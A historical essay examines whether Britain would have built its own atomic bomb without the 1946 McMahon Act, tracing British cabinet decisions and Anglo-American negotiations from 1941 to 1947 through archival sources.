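# Whether Britain would have built its own atomic bomb without the McMahon Act

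## The question and the events behind it

Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, in the Monte Bello islands off north-western Australia, and became the third nuclear power after the United States and the Soviet Union. British scientists had helped the Americans build their bomb during the Second World War, but the partnership ended soon after it. In the summer of 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, which made it a crime to pass atomic secrets to any foreign country, including Britain. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly authorised work on a British bomb.

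British officials were planning to make bomb material almost a year before the McMahon Act, and Washington was already turning down British requests for help before it passed. This makes it less clear that Britain built a bomb because the Act shut it out. Whether Britain would have built one without the Act is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had some past event been different. Nobody can test it directly, and the answer depends a good deal on which past event we suppose was different.

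### What an atomic bomb requires

A state that wants a usable atomic bomb needs fissile material, a weapon design and an aircraft to carry the bomb. Fissile material, which is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, is the slowest of these for a first programme to obtain. When one of its atoms splits, it releases neutrons that split others, and in a large enough mass this chain reaction causes an explosion.

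There are two ways to make the explosive material for a bomb. The first is to enrich natural uranium, of which less than one percent is uranium-235, the variety a uranium bomb needs. An enrichment plant raises that share by separating atoms that are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in weight, which takes an enormous amount of machinery and power. The second is to make plutonium in a pile, the 1940s word for a nuclear reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium fuel into plutonium. A separate plant then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, the two can be separated chemically, but the used fuel is so radioactive that nobody can safely go near it.

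The American wartime effort, the Manhattan Project, took both routes at once. According to the Department of Energy's *The Plutonium Path to the Bomb*, builders started on the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, in mid-1943. The first of its three production reactors began running in late September 1944, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium in February 1945. Even with hundreds of thousands of workers across the country, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the Americans did not have enough of either material for a bomb until mid-1945.

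The choice of material also limits the design. A uranium bomb can use the gun method, which fires one piece of uranium into another. In 1944 the Los Alamos scientists found that this would not work for plutonium and turned to implosion, in which a shell of conventional explosive squeezes the plutonium from all sides at once. They were unsure enough of implosion to test it first, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. A country that chose plutonium, as Britain did, therefore had to master the harder design.

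Britain's own industry built the aircraft to carry its atomic weapons, and American atomic law had little bearing on that work. These jets, the V-bombers, were still only coming into service in the summer of 1956, almost four years after the Monte Bello test.

### The wartime partnership

Serious British work on the bomb began before serious American work. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a moderate quantity of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful explosive. A committee of senior scientists, code-named Maud, spent a year checking the idea and in July 1941 set out the steps needed to build a uranium bomb. By September the prime minister, Winston Churchill, and the chiefs of staff had accepted its advice to continue. Andrew Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, therefore calls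 Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. Britain acted out of fear of a German bomb, so the decision is poor evidence of what a peacetime government would do, but it shows that Britain wanted a bomb before the United States refused to cooperate.

President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint atomic project in autumn 1941, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little enthusiasm. Within a year Britain wanted to collaborate and the Americans were reluctant. Britain lacked the steel and skilled men even for a pilot enrichment plant, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that the country's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset". Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to collaborate at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

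Britain and the United States pooled their work under the 1943 Quebec Agreement, reasoning that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Each promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the arrangement.

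The agreement provided for only a partial exchange of information. Scientific researchers working on the same part of the problem would share everything. Information on the design, construction and operation of large plants would be shared under case-by-case arrangements, and only where this helped to finish the wartime bomb project as early as possible. Churchill left the president to set the terms on which Britain would share in any postwar industrial or commercial benefits. The agreement did not entitle Britain to the drawings of an American reactor once the war was over.

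A second document came much closer to such a promise. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate in New York State, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a written record of their conversation. It said that full collaboration between the two governments on atomic energy, for both military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On the natural reading, neither government could end the collaboration alone.

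Britain's strongest claim to American help after the war rested on a page that Roosevelt and Churchill had initialled in private, and it was weak as a legal commitment. Brown writes that Roosevelt, who died in April 1945, never disclosed it to any member of his government. The officials who then had to deal with the British had no authenticated text. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask London for a copy, and Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, sent him a photograph of the British one.

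### The McMahon Act

Section 10 of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) bans the sharing of "restricted data". The term covers all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, or the use of that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over from the Manhattan Project, judged safe to publish. The ban therefore applies to reactors and power stations as well as bombs, and it makes no distinction between allies and enemies.

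The penalties depended on intent. Someone who disclosed restricted data to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Someone who meant only to secure an advantage for a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $20,000. For a person who only had reason to believe the data would be used that way, the maximum was ten years and $10,000. Brown's summary mentions only the death penalty, but an American engineer who gave pile drawings to a British friend out of loyalty to the old alliance would have risked prison rather than execution.

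The Act also prohibited exchanging information with other nations, even on industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Commission could not supply fissile material to any foreign government, and the Act's provisions on military research did not allow anyone to export a weapon. Because information, material and finished bombs came under separate prohibitions, a different American policy might have relaxed one and kept the others.

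Section 8 of the Act allowed any later treaty approved by the Senate, or any later agreement approved by Congress, to override whatever in the Act conflicted with it. The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire did not qualify, since both predated the Act and neither had gone before Congress.

President Harry Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. *Executive Order 9816* (Truman, 1946) transferred the Manhattan Project's property and staff to the Atomic Energy Commission as of midnight on 31 December, and the Act's entry into force is usually dated to 1 January 1947. By then Washington had been withholding information about atomic plants from Britain for most of a year. In this report, "the cutoff" means the whole American withdrawal from atomic sharing with Britain, including the refusals of late 1945 and early 1946, and "the McMahon Act" means only the statute.

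### What Britain did

Clement Attlee became prime minister in July 1945 and in August set up GEN 75, a small ministerial committee on atomic matters. Planning for plutonium production began in September. On 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act came into force, a different committee, GEN 163, held its only meeting and authorised research and development on atomic weapons under special secrecy.

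The government then put William Penney in charge of the weapon. He was a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki. The first production pile, at Sellafield on the Cumberland coast, began running in 1950 and by 1952 was yielding usable plutonium, according to the Nuclear Museum's *British Nuclear Program* (2017). Penney's team exploded the bomb inside the hull of an old frigate, HMS Plym, moored in the Monte Bello lagoon.

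Britain built "its own" bomb in the sense that British staff made it and British ministers controlled it. But its design followed the American plutonium bomb, which Penney and his colleagues reconstructed from what they had learned in the United States, and some of its plutonium came from Canada.

### Three answers

One view is that the end of American cooperation caused the British programme. The National Archives' *Operation Hurricane*, an introduction to the official film of the 1952 test, says that the United States ended all nuclear cooperation and that "as a consequence" the Labour government authorised a British bomb. Most people meet this version first, but it is a one-sentence summary with no supporting argument. It also overstates the break, because the two governments went on buying and dividing uranium ore together throughout. The American refusal did come before the British decision,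 but that alone cannot show that one caused the other.

A second answer is that the cutoff altered the timing or form of a programme that Britain would have had anyway. Brown's chronology fits this answer best. In his account, the British drew up contingency plans for plutonium in September 1945 and launched an independent weapons programme in January 1947, when United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy were making no progress and, in American eyes, the Act had displaced the wartime agreements. Gordon Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, also supports this answer. It summarises Attlee's complaint to Truman in 1946 that Britain, having given up its own projects during the war, was entitled to information that would help it solve "more expeditiously" the problems of a programme it had already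 begun. On this view, the lack of help could have delayed the programme, made it more expensive and pushed Britain towards a wholly national effort, without determining whether Britain had a programme.

The third answer is that the cutoff made little difference. *What's the Context?*, a post on the British government's history blog, argues that the January 1947 decision formalised what many had assumed since Hiroshima (*What's the Context?*, 2022). When Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, nobody contradicted him. That silence is evidence of the mood in the Commons, but it did not commit money or steel to a bomb. The post also lists the American refusal among the circumstances ministers had to weigh, so it does not call the refusal irrelevant.

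### Three versions of "without the McMahon Act"

Some of the disagreement comes from the question itself. "Without the McMahon Act" can describe at least three different pasts.

In the counterfactual closest to what happened, Congress passes no ban but the administration still declines to help. This was the actual situation for several months in 1946, before the Act became law. The Combined Policy Committee reached deadlock in April. Truman then told Attlee that the "full and effective cooperation" they had agreed on the previous November covered only basic scientific information, and that he had never meant to promise designs for a plutonium plant or help in building one. If the Act had never passed and the administration had still refused to help, British engineers would have started 1947 with the same knowledge they actually had. The main difference would have come later, since a president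 could have changed the policy without first persuading Congress.

Under full exchange, the United States would have shared the plant and weapon information that Britain thought it had been promised at Hyde Park. This would have required a different president, or at least a different reading of the promises, as well as a different Congress. Full exchange would have removed a grievance and many technical obstacles, but Britain would still have had to build piles and make plutonium to get a bomb.

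In the third version, the United States makes the bombs and places some of them in Britain or under British control. The British had something like this in mind early on. In the reminiscences printed as *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Truman recalled that their position in 1946 was that, until international control took effect, they should have atomic weapons made available to them "or at least" the data to start their own production. If Truman reported them accurately, the data was their second choice. Bombs in Britain under American orders, unlike bombs under British control, would not have let a British prime minister decide whether to use them, and having that decision was one reason some in London wanted a bomb.

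The answer depends on what the United States would have shared without the Act. TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* reported a British proposal from later negotiations, under which the United States would make atomic bombs for itself, Britain and Canada for at least three years. Britain would suspend its own production but continue its research, and in return it would get a full exchange of information and have some bombs stored in Britain. The British were therefore prepared to stop making the material for their own bombs, at least for a time, if they could have American ones. If the United States had offered only information, Britain would have had good reason to keep its piles running, and with American experience to draw on, it would probably have had its own bomb sooner. With neither bombs nor information, Britain would have been in the same position as in the spring of 1946, when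 it was planning to make plutonium without American help.

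## British government records: what was decided before the Act

The papers of Attlee's government date the steps towards a British bomb precisely enough to compare them with the American withdrawal. Because that withdrawal has no single date, the table shows when each step came relative to both the American refusal at the Combined Policy Committee on 15 April 1946 and the McMahon Act that followed.

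| Date | Who acted | Step | Position relative to the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | Maud committee | Report urging work on a uranium bomb | Four years before |
| 28 August 1945 | Attlee | Memorandum to GEN 75 on the atomic bomb | Before |
| September–October 1945 | Attlee's government | Research centre, about £1 million to build and £500,000 a year to run | Before |
| 10 October 1945 | Chiefs of Staff | Advice not to delay a British bomb | Before |
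| 18 December 1945 | GEN 75 | Plutonium pile and separation plant, about £20 million | As American reluctance began; Britain still expected help |
| 1 January 1946 | Chiefs of Staff | Request for hundreds of bombs | As above |
| 22 July 1946 | Cabinet Defence Committee | Agreement that Britain should acquire atomic weapons | After the refusal, ten days before Truman signed the Act |
| 9 August 1946 | Air force | Formal request for a bomb | Eight days after Truman signed |
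| 25 October 1946 | GEN 75 | Enrichment plant, £30–40 million over five years | After the signing, before the Act took effect |
| 8 January 1947 | GEN 163 | Work on the weapon itself | A week after the Act took effect |

### Wartime groundwork

The Maud committee considered the postwar period as well as the war. *The Roles Played by the British Chiefs of Staff Committee* (Wheeler, 1988), a doctoral thesis that draws on the released files, quotes the committee's view that no nation "would care to risk being caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities". That argument applies whenever another state has the bomb. By May 1944 British officials in Washington were applying it to the years after the war. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had suggested keeping no bombs in Britain because it was so exposed to attack. The officials replied that Britain must have some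 weapons under its own control.

Wheeler holds that the Churchill government decided "in principle" during the war to build a British bomb. If so, it had no factory to produce one. In July 1942, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*, Anderson advised Churchill to move the design work and the staff to the United States.

Very few people in London were party to the decision. In the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, the historian Peter Hennessy writes that no Cabinet or Cabinet committee dealt with the bomb before Attlee took office. When Anderson proposed in March 1944 to tell the ministers in charge of the armed services, Churchill replied "I do not agree". Attlee, deputy prime minister in the wartime coalition, recalled that he did not know the bomb was nearly ready when the coalition broke up. The Labour government therefore inherited scientists who knew a great deal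 about making a bomb, but no Cabinet decision to carry out or reverse.

The Labour government that took office in July 1945 inherited a plan for a research centre. Six British physicists had met in Washington in November 1944 and proposed a national atomic research establishment, which they expected to cost about £1.5 million. The committee that supervised British atomic work endorsed the idea in April 1945.

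### From Hiroshima to the plutonium pile

Attlee's memorandum of 28 August 1945 was the first paper that GEN 75 considered. In his *Introduction* to the British Academy's collection of these documents, Quinlan infers from its blunt style that Attlee wrote it himself. Attlee wrote that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". He also wrote that the invention had made it essential to end wars, and for the next few months he pressed Truman for a new international order. Attlee took retaliation for granted before anyone had asked him to approve a British weapon, but the memorandum did not commit the government to making one.

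The government next decided to build a research centre. Wheeler dates the decision to September, and on 29 October Attlee announced it to the House of Commons, saying the centre would cost about £1 million to build. The site was an airfield at Harwell, south of Oxford. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, told the Americans that autumn that the centre would deal with all aspects of atomic energy and would include a pile to make material for research. He said his government was also considering large plants to produce fissile material but had reached no conclusion. Halifax presented this as a way for Britain to play its part in a common plan.

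George Harrison, one of the Americans present, assumed that a British pile would lead Britain to request more of the jointly held uranium, and asked whether the committee should discuss this at once. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, said it was too early because London had not yet settled its general policy on production.

On 10 October 1945 the Chiefs of Staff advised that the best defence against the new weapon was likely to be the ability to retaliate. They accepted that international control might be the only alternative to mutual destruction, but they could not see how anyone would inspect the remoter parts of the Soviet Union. They argued that work on a British bomb should not wait for negotiations, because delay "might well prove fatal to the security of the British Commonwealth". In Wheeler's account their reasons were Britain's vulnerability and the risk of Soviet cheating,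 and both would have applied whether or not the United States shared its secrets.

GEN 75 approved a plutonium pile on 18 December 1945 and kept open the option of a second. The pile and the plant to extract its plutonium would cost about £20 million and supply enough for some 15 bombs a year. Ministers gave the work "the highest urgency and importance". They preferred plutonium to uranium-235 because it was the more efficient explosive and choosing it would not hold back a civil atomic programme. Attlee observed that the number of piles would depend on how many bombs the government thought necessary.

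According to the British Academy's chronology, GEN 75 authorised a pile "at Windscale", the name then given to the Sellafield works, in December 1945. The location cannot be quite right, because by May 1946 officials had considered possible sites only in a preliminary way. The approval was also less firm than it sounds. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto 2015), a study of the British atomic files for 1945 and 1946, describes a GEN 75 meeting on 15 February 1946 at which ministers noted that Britain had no experts in building piles. The committee recommended building an experimental pile at Harwell first and then reviewing the policy.

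The day after GEN 75 approved the pile, the Chiefs of Staff discussed how many bombs each country might make. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the minutes, *Meeting with Directors of Intelligence* (1945), dates the discussion to 19 December. According to The National Archives' *'Only a bold course can save civilisation'*, the Chiefs thought that Britain and Canada together could be making 60 bombs a year by 1950, when the United States would probably be able to make 300. They expected the Soviet Union to reach 50 a year by 1953. Sixty a year was four times the expected output of the approved pile.

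Attlee seems to have received the Chiefs of Staff's stockpile requirement on 1 January 1946. They wanted hundreds of bombs rather than scores, and later put the figure at 200 by 1957. At 15 bombs a year, 200 would take more than thirteen years. Ministers had agreed to a much smaller programme than the Chiefs wanted, so the Chiefs' papers are a poor guide to how much the government would spend.

### Carrying on after the refusal

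Less than three weeks after the April deadlock, the Commonwealth prime ministers met in London. *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), is the fullest account of the programme in the months between the refusal and the Act. Lord Portal, the wartime head of the air force, who had become Controller of Production of Atomic Energy in March, described the plans to the meeting on 3 May.

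Research at Harwell would begin early in 1947. A production headquarters at Risley, in Lancashire, was recruiting staff. A factory at Springfields, near Preston, was due to make its first uranium metal around the end of 1947 and would then need a year to make enough to start the pile. Britain could therefore have no plutonium before 1949, even if every stage stayed on schedule.

Attlee told the meeting that Britain still hoped for an understanding with the Americans on the full exchange of scientific and technical information. He was sceptical that international inspectors could control atomic energy. Summing up, he said it was "essential that we should go ahead in the meantime" with research and with finding uranium in the Commonwealth.

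A Foreign Office file of 5 June 1946, which Roitto cites, contains an estimate that losing American help would make the British project more expensive and delay its plants by six to eighteen months, but would not stop it. Its contributors made this estimate even though the file concerned an appeal to Truman, which gave them good reason to stress the damage.

In July a committee under Sir Henry Tizard, a leading government scientist, estimated that between 30 and 120 accurately delivered atomic bombs would cause Britain to collapse without an invasion. The Chiefs of Staff recommended that Britain acquire atomic weapons, and the Cabinet's Defence Committee agreed on 22 July. By 26 July the air staff had drafted a specification for a bomber that could carry one 10,000-pound bomb to a target 2,000 nautical miles from base.

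On 9 August the head of the air force, Lord Tedder, formally asked the Ministry of Supply for an atomic bomb. Truman had signed the McMahon Act eight days earlier, but Tedder's request was the next administrative step after the Defence Committee's agreement and the bomber specification, not a response to the Act.

Secondary accounts can confuse the order of these events. Roitto writes at one point that the McMahon bill became law when the Senate passed it on 1 June 1946, although he also correctly dates Truman's signature to 1 August. The June date would wrongly put the Defence Committee's agreement after the Act.

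### The enrichment plant

The American refusal most clearly affected the argument over an enrichment plant. Portal had been doubtful about relying on a pile since the spring. He had heard of serious trouble with the American piles at Hanford, and when he visited the United States in May 1946, Groves advised him not to build a pile. British scientists also wanted an enrichment plant to restore the uranium-235 content of used fuel so that they could put it back into a pile, which would stretch a scarce supply of uranium.

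GEN 75 considered the plant on 25 October 1946. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Sir Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade, argued that the economic recovery could not bear its cost of £30–40 million over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on the plant and got his way. The record of the meeting, as Roitto summarises it, links the project's new needs to the American refusal to supply "know-how". It also includes a suggestion that ministers might postpone decisions until they had approached Truman again.

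Bevin's best-known remark about the bomb, that it must have a "bloody Union Jack" on top of it, comes from this meeting. Hennessy points out that it does not appear in the minutes. The source is Sir Michael Perrin, Portal's deputy, who was present and repeated the remark in a BBC television programme in September 1982. Perrin also remembered that the meeting was about to reject the plant because of its cost when Bevin arrived late. He was speaking 36 years afterwards, but his memory is not the only evidence of the disagreement over money. If he was right that the plant was close to rejection, Bevin's arrival saved a large part of the atomic programme.

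In October 1946, GEN 75 was considering the enrichment plant, not whether Britain should have a bomb. The pile had already been approved. Accounts that quote Bevin as if he were settling that question overstate what was decided that month.

### How the formal decision arose

By the autumn of 1946 the government was preparing to make plutonium and the air force had asked for a bomb, but no minister had authorised anyone to design one. Perrin pointed out on 24 September that the government had laid down no definite policy on the purely military uses of atomic energy or on the manufacture of bombs.

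The lack of authorisation for a bomb became a practical problem in October, when William Penney returned to his post in charge of the Ministry of Supply's armament research. He had spent much of the year helping the Americans with their atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Portal asked him for a scheme for an atomic weapons section. Penney's report of 1 November, which he typed himself for secrecy, set out the organisation and staff he needed and proposed housing the work at existing military sites, chiefly Fort Halstead in Kent. He could not recruit the staff to design a bomb until the government authorised one.

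Perrin returned to the point in notes to Portal on 12 November. He wrote that there was a "tacit assumption" that Britain would make bombs, that the Chiefs of Staff were working out how many they needed, and that the Ministry of Supply was already budgeting for weapons research. He thought it was time for "a definite ruling". Wheeler therefore attributes the timing of the January decision to pressure from officials who needed authority for Penney's work. Nothing he quotes from their papers refers to the McMahon Act.

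Portal wrote to Attlee on 19 November that a decision was required. He outlined several courses, including not making atomic weapons at all, an option he had no doubt ministers should reject. Attlee's files contain a further note by Portal, which the British Academy's *List of Documents and Illustrations* dates to 31 December 1946, the day before the American law took effect. On 7 January the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Edward Bridges, sent Attlee a paper headed "Research on Atomic Weapons", and GEN 163 met the next day.

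Attlee and five other ministers attended the January meeting. Dalton and Cripps, who had opposed the enrichment plant in October, did not, and *What's the Context?* calls the absence of the spending ministers "no coincidence". Wheeler's thesis attributes the decision to GEN 75 on one page but names the right committee a few pages later. The difference matters because GEN 75 included Dalton and Cripps, the two ministers most likely to ask what the bomb would cost. Bevin's recorded argument was that Britain could not accept an American monopoly, so the cutoff was part of the discussion, though it had not prompted the meeting.

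### Making the material and making the bomb

The records contain two kinds of decision, and they bear on the McMahon Act differently. The decisions to build the research centre and the pile concerned atomic energy in general and the production of fissile material. A government could have carried out both and stopped there, using the pile and its plutonium for research and eventually for power. Competition between military and civil uses was already a concern. At the May 1946 meeting the Australian prime minister, Ben Chifley, asked whether military work might take so much of the scarce fissile material that industry would suffer. The minutes record no direct reply.

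The two purposes were hard to separate, and ministers made little effort to do so. The estimate for the pile gave its output in bombs, and Attlee said that the need for bombs would determine how many piles to build. The December 1945 decision is therefore good evidence that he and his colleagues wanted the means to make atomic weapons, but weaker evidence that they had decided to make them.

The McMahon Act cannot have made Britain start a bomb programme. Before Congress passed it, British ministers had approved a research centre and a plutonium pile, and the Defence Committee had agreed that Britain should have the weapon. The six-to-eighteen-month estimate also predates the Act.

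The dates are much less useful for judging whether the programme would have produced a bomb, because ministers had several more chances to cancel it. In February 1946 GEN 75 was ready to review the policy once Britain had an experimental pile, and in October ministers nearly rejected the enrichment plant because of its cost. Portal's letter explicitly gave Attlee the option of not building a weapon. Each time, Britain already lacked the help it wanted, so the records cannot show what the same ministers would have done if American plant drawings or bombs had been available.

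There was little opposition to the weapon inside the government. Wheeler found only one dissenter among its official advisers, the physicist Patrick Blackett, who sat on Anderson's atomic advisory committee. Blackett argued from November 1945 that a British bomb would make the Soviet Union more suspicious and that Britain should stay neutral between the two powers. The Chiefs of Staff dismissed his case curtly. Nobody told him about the decision of 8 January, and he was still putting his objections to Attlee the following month.

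Attlee himself had doubts about atomic strategy. On 5 January 1947 he sent Bevin a memorandum attacking the Chiefs' plan to threaten the Soviet Union with air attack from bases in the Middle East. He thought the plan would provoke Moscow rather than deter it. Three days later he agreed to build the weapon, and Wheeler found no sign that he or any senior minister tried to halt the programme. Wheeler thinks the Chiefs would very likely have threatened to resign if Attlee had tried, as they apparently did over the Middle East bases, but he calls their likely role a "historical unknown".

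### Did ministers expect the refusal?

Ministers approved the pile in December 1945, before the Act was passed, so the Act could not have caused that decision. But if they approved it because they already expected the Americans to shut Britain out, the expected cutoff could still explain the programme.

In *Evatt to Chifley*, a 1945 message to his prime minister, Australia's foreign minister reported that the United States was anxious to confine large-scale production to North America. He added that Britain and the Dominions could carry out the project on an adequate scale within the Empire. According to Roitto, the Americans warned the British during the November 1945 talks in Washington that a new domestic law might change the terms of cooperation. A memorandum that Groves and Anderson negotiated at the same talks limited "full and effective cooperation" to basic research. Roitto also thinks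 that British officials had hinted at a separate national project before the talks to put pressure on Washington, so some of the early plans may have been partly a bargaining move.

The British files from the following weeks nevertheless suggest that ministers and officials expected to get American help. On 4 December, two weeks before GEN 75 approved the pile, Anderson's committee was drafting instructions for the British negotiators, who were to ask for full help with building Britain's own piles. In early January officials in London wanted to borrow a small team of American engineers to help start the project, which would have been unlikely if ministers had written off American help. On 15 February GEN 75 was satisfied with the drafts of a new agreement.

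The December decision is therefore weak evidence of whether Britain would have begun without any prospect of help. It is better evidence of what Britain would have done under full exchange, because British officials expected to get American plant information soon and meant to use it in British piles. The papers do not show how ministers would have treated an offer of American bombs, since they had no such offer in December 1945.

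A weaker form of the objection survives, which is that ministers may well have been influenced by a worry that the Americans might one day change their minds, even if they did not expect a refusal. That worry would have remained if Congress had never passed the Act, because any president could have ended an arrangement that rested on private understandings. On 6 June 1946, Attlee made his last appeal to Truman before the Act, going back over the whole history of the wartime agreements. By then the production headquarters at Risley had been open for four months.

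## American records: why Washington stopped sharing

When Attlee sent that appeal, the Americans had been withholding plant information for about nine months. In Truman's paraphrase of the message in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Attlee recalled that when the war ended, the Americans told the British they must stop supplying information until the two governments had made new arrangements. No American law yet required them to stop.

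The State Department's published documents show that the administration had already stopped sharing before the McMahon Act passed, and spent the winter and spring of 1946 finding reasons not to start again. The popular account puts the break later. *Sharing Atom Secrets*, a newspaper article in Papers Past written six years after the Act, said that the law ended "in one swift stroke" an arrangement that Roosevelt and Churchill had pledged at Quebec.

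### The November promise

American reluctance to cooperate was visible before the British arrived to negotiate. On 10 October 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, told the secretaries of war and the navy that the United States did not yet know enough about atomic energy, or about the future world, to discuss international cooperation. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he added that he felt closest to General Groves's views. Byrnes was talking about other countries in general, but he made no exception for Britain.

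Attlee went to Washington in November to revive the wartime cooperation. On 15 November he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, publicly asked the United Nations to set up an atomic energy commission. In the text published by the Truman Library (1945), the commission's tasks include making proposals for exchanging basic scientific information among all nations and for controlling atomic energy.

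The next day the three leaders signed a private three-point memorandum. As Arneson quotes it, they desired "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy", wanted the Combined Policy Committee and the joint uranium-buying agency to continue, and asked the committee to recommend suitable arrangements. The memorandum did not mention plants or define "full". The longer paper that Groves and Anderson prepared at the same talks was narrower, so the two governments had different ideas of what they had agreed.

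The committee met in December to turn these papers into a new agreement. According to minutes published by the US State Department, the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, explained that there had been too little time in November to draft a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement. The committee gave the job to Groves, Roger Makins of the British embassy and a Canadian. It wanted an executive agreement, which a president can make without a vote in the Senate. At the same meeting the members reaffirmed their policy of trying to control every uranium deposit they could. This cooperation over ore continued while the sharing of information had to wait for a new agreement.

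### The failed drafts

The American draft appeared generous. It promised full and effective cooperation in exchanging the information each of the three governments needed for its own atomic programme, and this would have covered British piles. Truman and Attlee would also exchange letters freeing Britain from the Quebec clause that let the president set the terms for British commercial use of atomic energy.

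While the committee was considering the draft, its American members raised Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires member states to register their treaties and international agreements with the UN Secretariat for publication. The Quebec Agreement was older than the Charter and could stay secret, but its replacement would have to be published. The Americans also worried about how a published atomic pact between three allies would look to the other governments about to discuss international control, especially the Soviet Union.

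To get round this, the British proposed in April that the three governments sign nothing new and record their conclusions in the committee's minutes until the UN talks were over. The American members, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the basis of cooperation laid down at Quebec, so they would have to report it. The British pointed out that the November memorandum was then worth nothing. The Americans answered that nothing should be done to compromise the UN discussions, and the committee passed the matter back to the governments.

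Registration was a real problem, but it cannot have been the only obstacle. In June Attlee complained that the Americans would not make a new agreement, would not proceed on the old ones and would not continue cooperation by administrative action. Article 102 applies only to the first refusal. In January 1948 the United States accepted an agreed minute of the Combined Policy Committee to replace the Quebec Agreement, an arrangement very close to the one it had rejected in April 1946. The Charter had not changed, but by then Washington wanted uranium held in Britain and had largely given up on the UN talks.

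The concern about those talks was more substantial. Attlee treated it as reasonable when he spoke to the Commonwealth prime ministers on 3 May 1946. In the minutes published by DFAT, he says the Americans were "naturally anxious" that no new bilateral understanding should prejudice the UN proceedings. They also did not want American knowledge to spread further before they knew what they might have to concede there.

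Groves, who had resisted sharing with Britain during the war, was closely involved throughout. He wrote or co-wrote nine of the thirty documents in *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, the State Department's published selection of its papers for 1946. That count is only a rough sign of his influence, because the editors chose which papers to print, but he also sat on the drafting group whose agreement failed.

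### Truman and Attlee

Attlee took the dispute to the president the day after the committee deadlocked on 15 April. He argued that "full and effective cooperation" had to mean at least a full interchange of information and a fair division of uranium. The wartime partners had chosen to build the large plants in the United States, so the engineering knowledge had accumulated there. If the Americans kept it to themselves, Britain would be disadvantaged by a decision that both governments had made for the sake of the war.

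In his reply of 20 April, Truman limited the promise to basic science. He wrote that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to help with British plants after the war, so any such duty had to come from the November memorandum. He said he would not have signed the memorandum if anyone had told him that this was the intention.

He then objected on political grounds that helping Britain build an atomic plant would be "exceedingly unwise" for both countries, because people would say that the three leaders had called for international control one day and arranged for another plant the next.

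Even his offer to share basic science went about as far as the American military would accept. In their guidance for the UN negotiations, which the State Department later published, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to the ordinary peacetime exchange of basic science only within limits.

Truman was probably sincere about his own understanding, but his officials had reason to know better. Patterson, Groves and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime science adviser, had all been at the October 1945 meeting where Halifax mentioned that Britain might build large plants. They knew only that this was possible. Either nobody told Truman before he signed, or he did not connect it with the text he was signing.

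Attlee answered on 6 June, though Truman's memoirs date the message to the 7th. He wrote that the Quebec Agreement had not ruled out exchanges on large plants and that British negotiators had made clear that their programme would include such plants. He rejected the idea that cooperation would contradict the public declaration, arguing that the three governments had been able to issue it because of their special position. He asked why they should stop pooling information when they went on pooling ore. The archive summary of the copy in Truman's files, *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), adds that he mentioned the Senate's passage of the atomic energy bill, though it garbles the bill's name.

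Truman did not reply. He explained in his memoirs that he could not make a policy statement to Britain until Congress had acted. The message was still unanswered in early February 1947, when Makins called on Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to suggest what a reply might contain.

Canada might have settled what the memorandum meant, since its prime minister had signed it too. Attlee urged Mackenzie King to take a strong position, but King declined. His embassy instead sent a letter saying that Canada had shown its understanding by giving the United States full information on all its atomic work and by having an American official permanently stationed at its research plant at Chalk River, Ontario. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, called the letter a way of avoiding any interpretation. It does lean towards the British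 reading, since Canada would presumably not have shared everything about its plants if it had understood cooperation to stop at basic science.

### Did the British programme help cause the cutoff?

Some American documents suggest that Britain's own plans contributed to Washington's refusal to share. Arneson lists three developments that unsettled the partnership after the war. The first is Britain's decision to start its own production programme, for which it would need raw materials and industrial know-how. The others are the need for international control and the prospect of American legislation.

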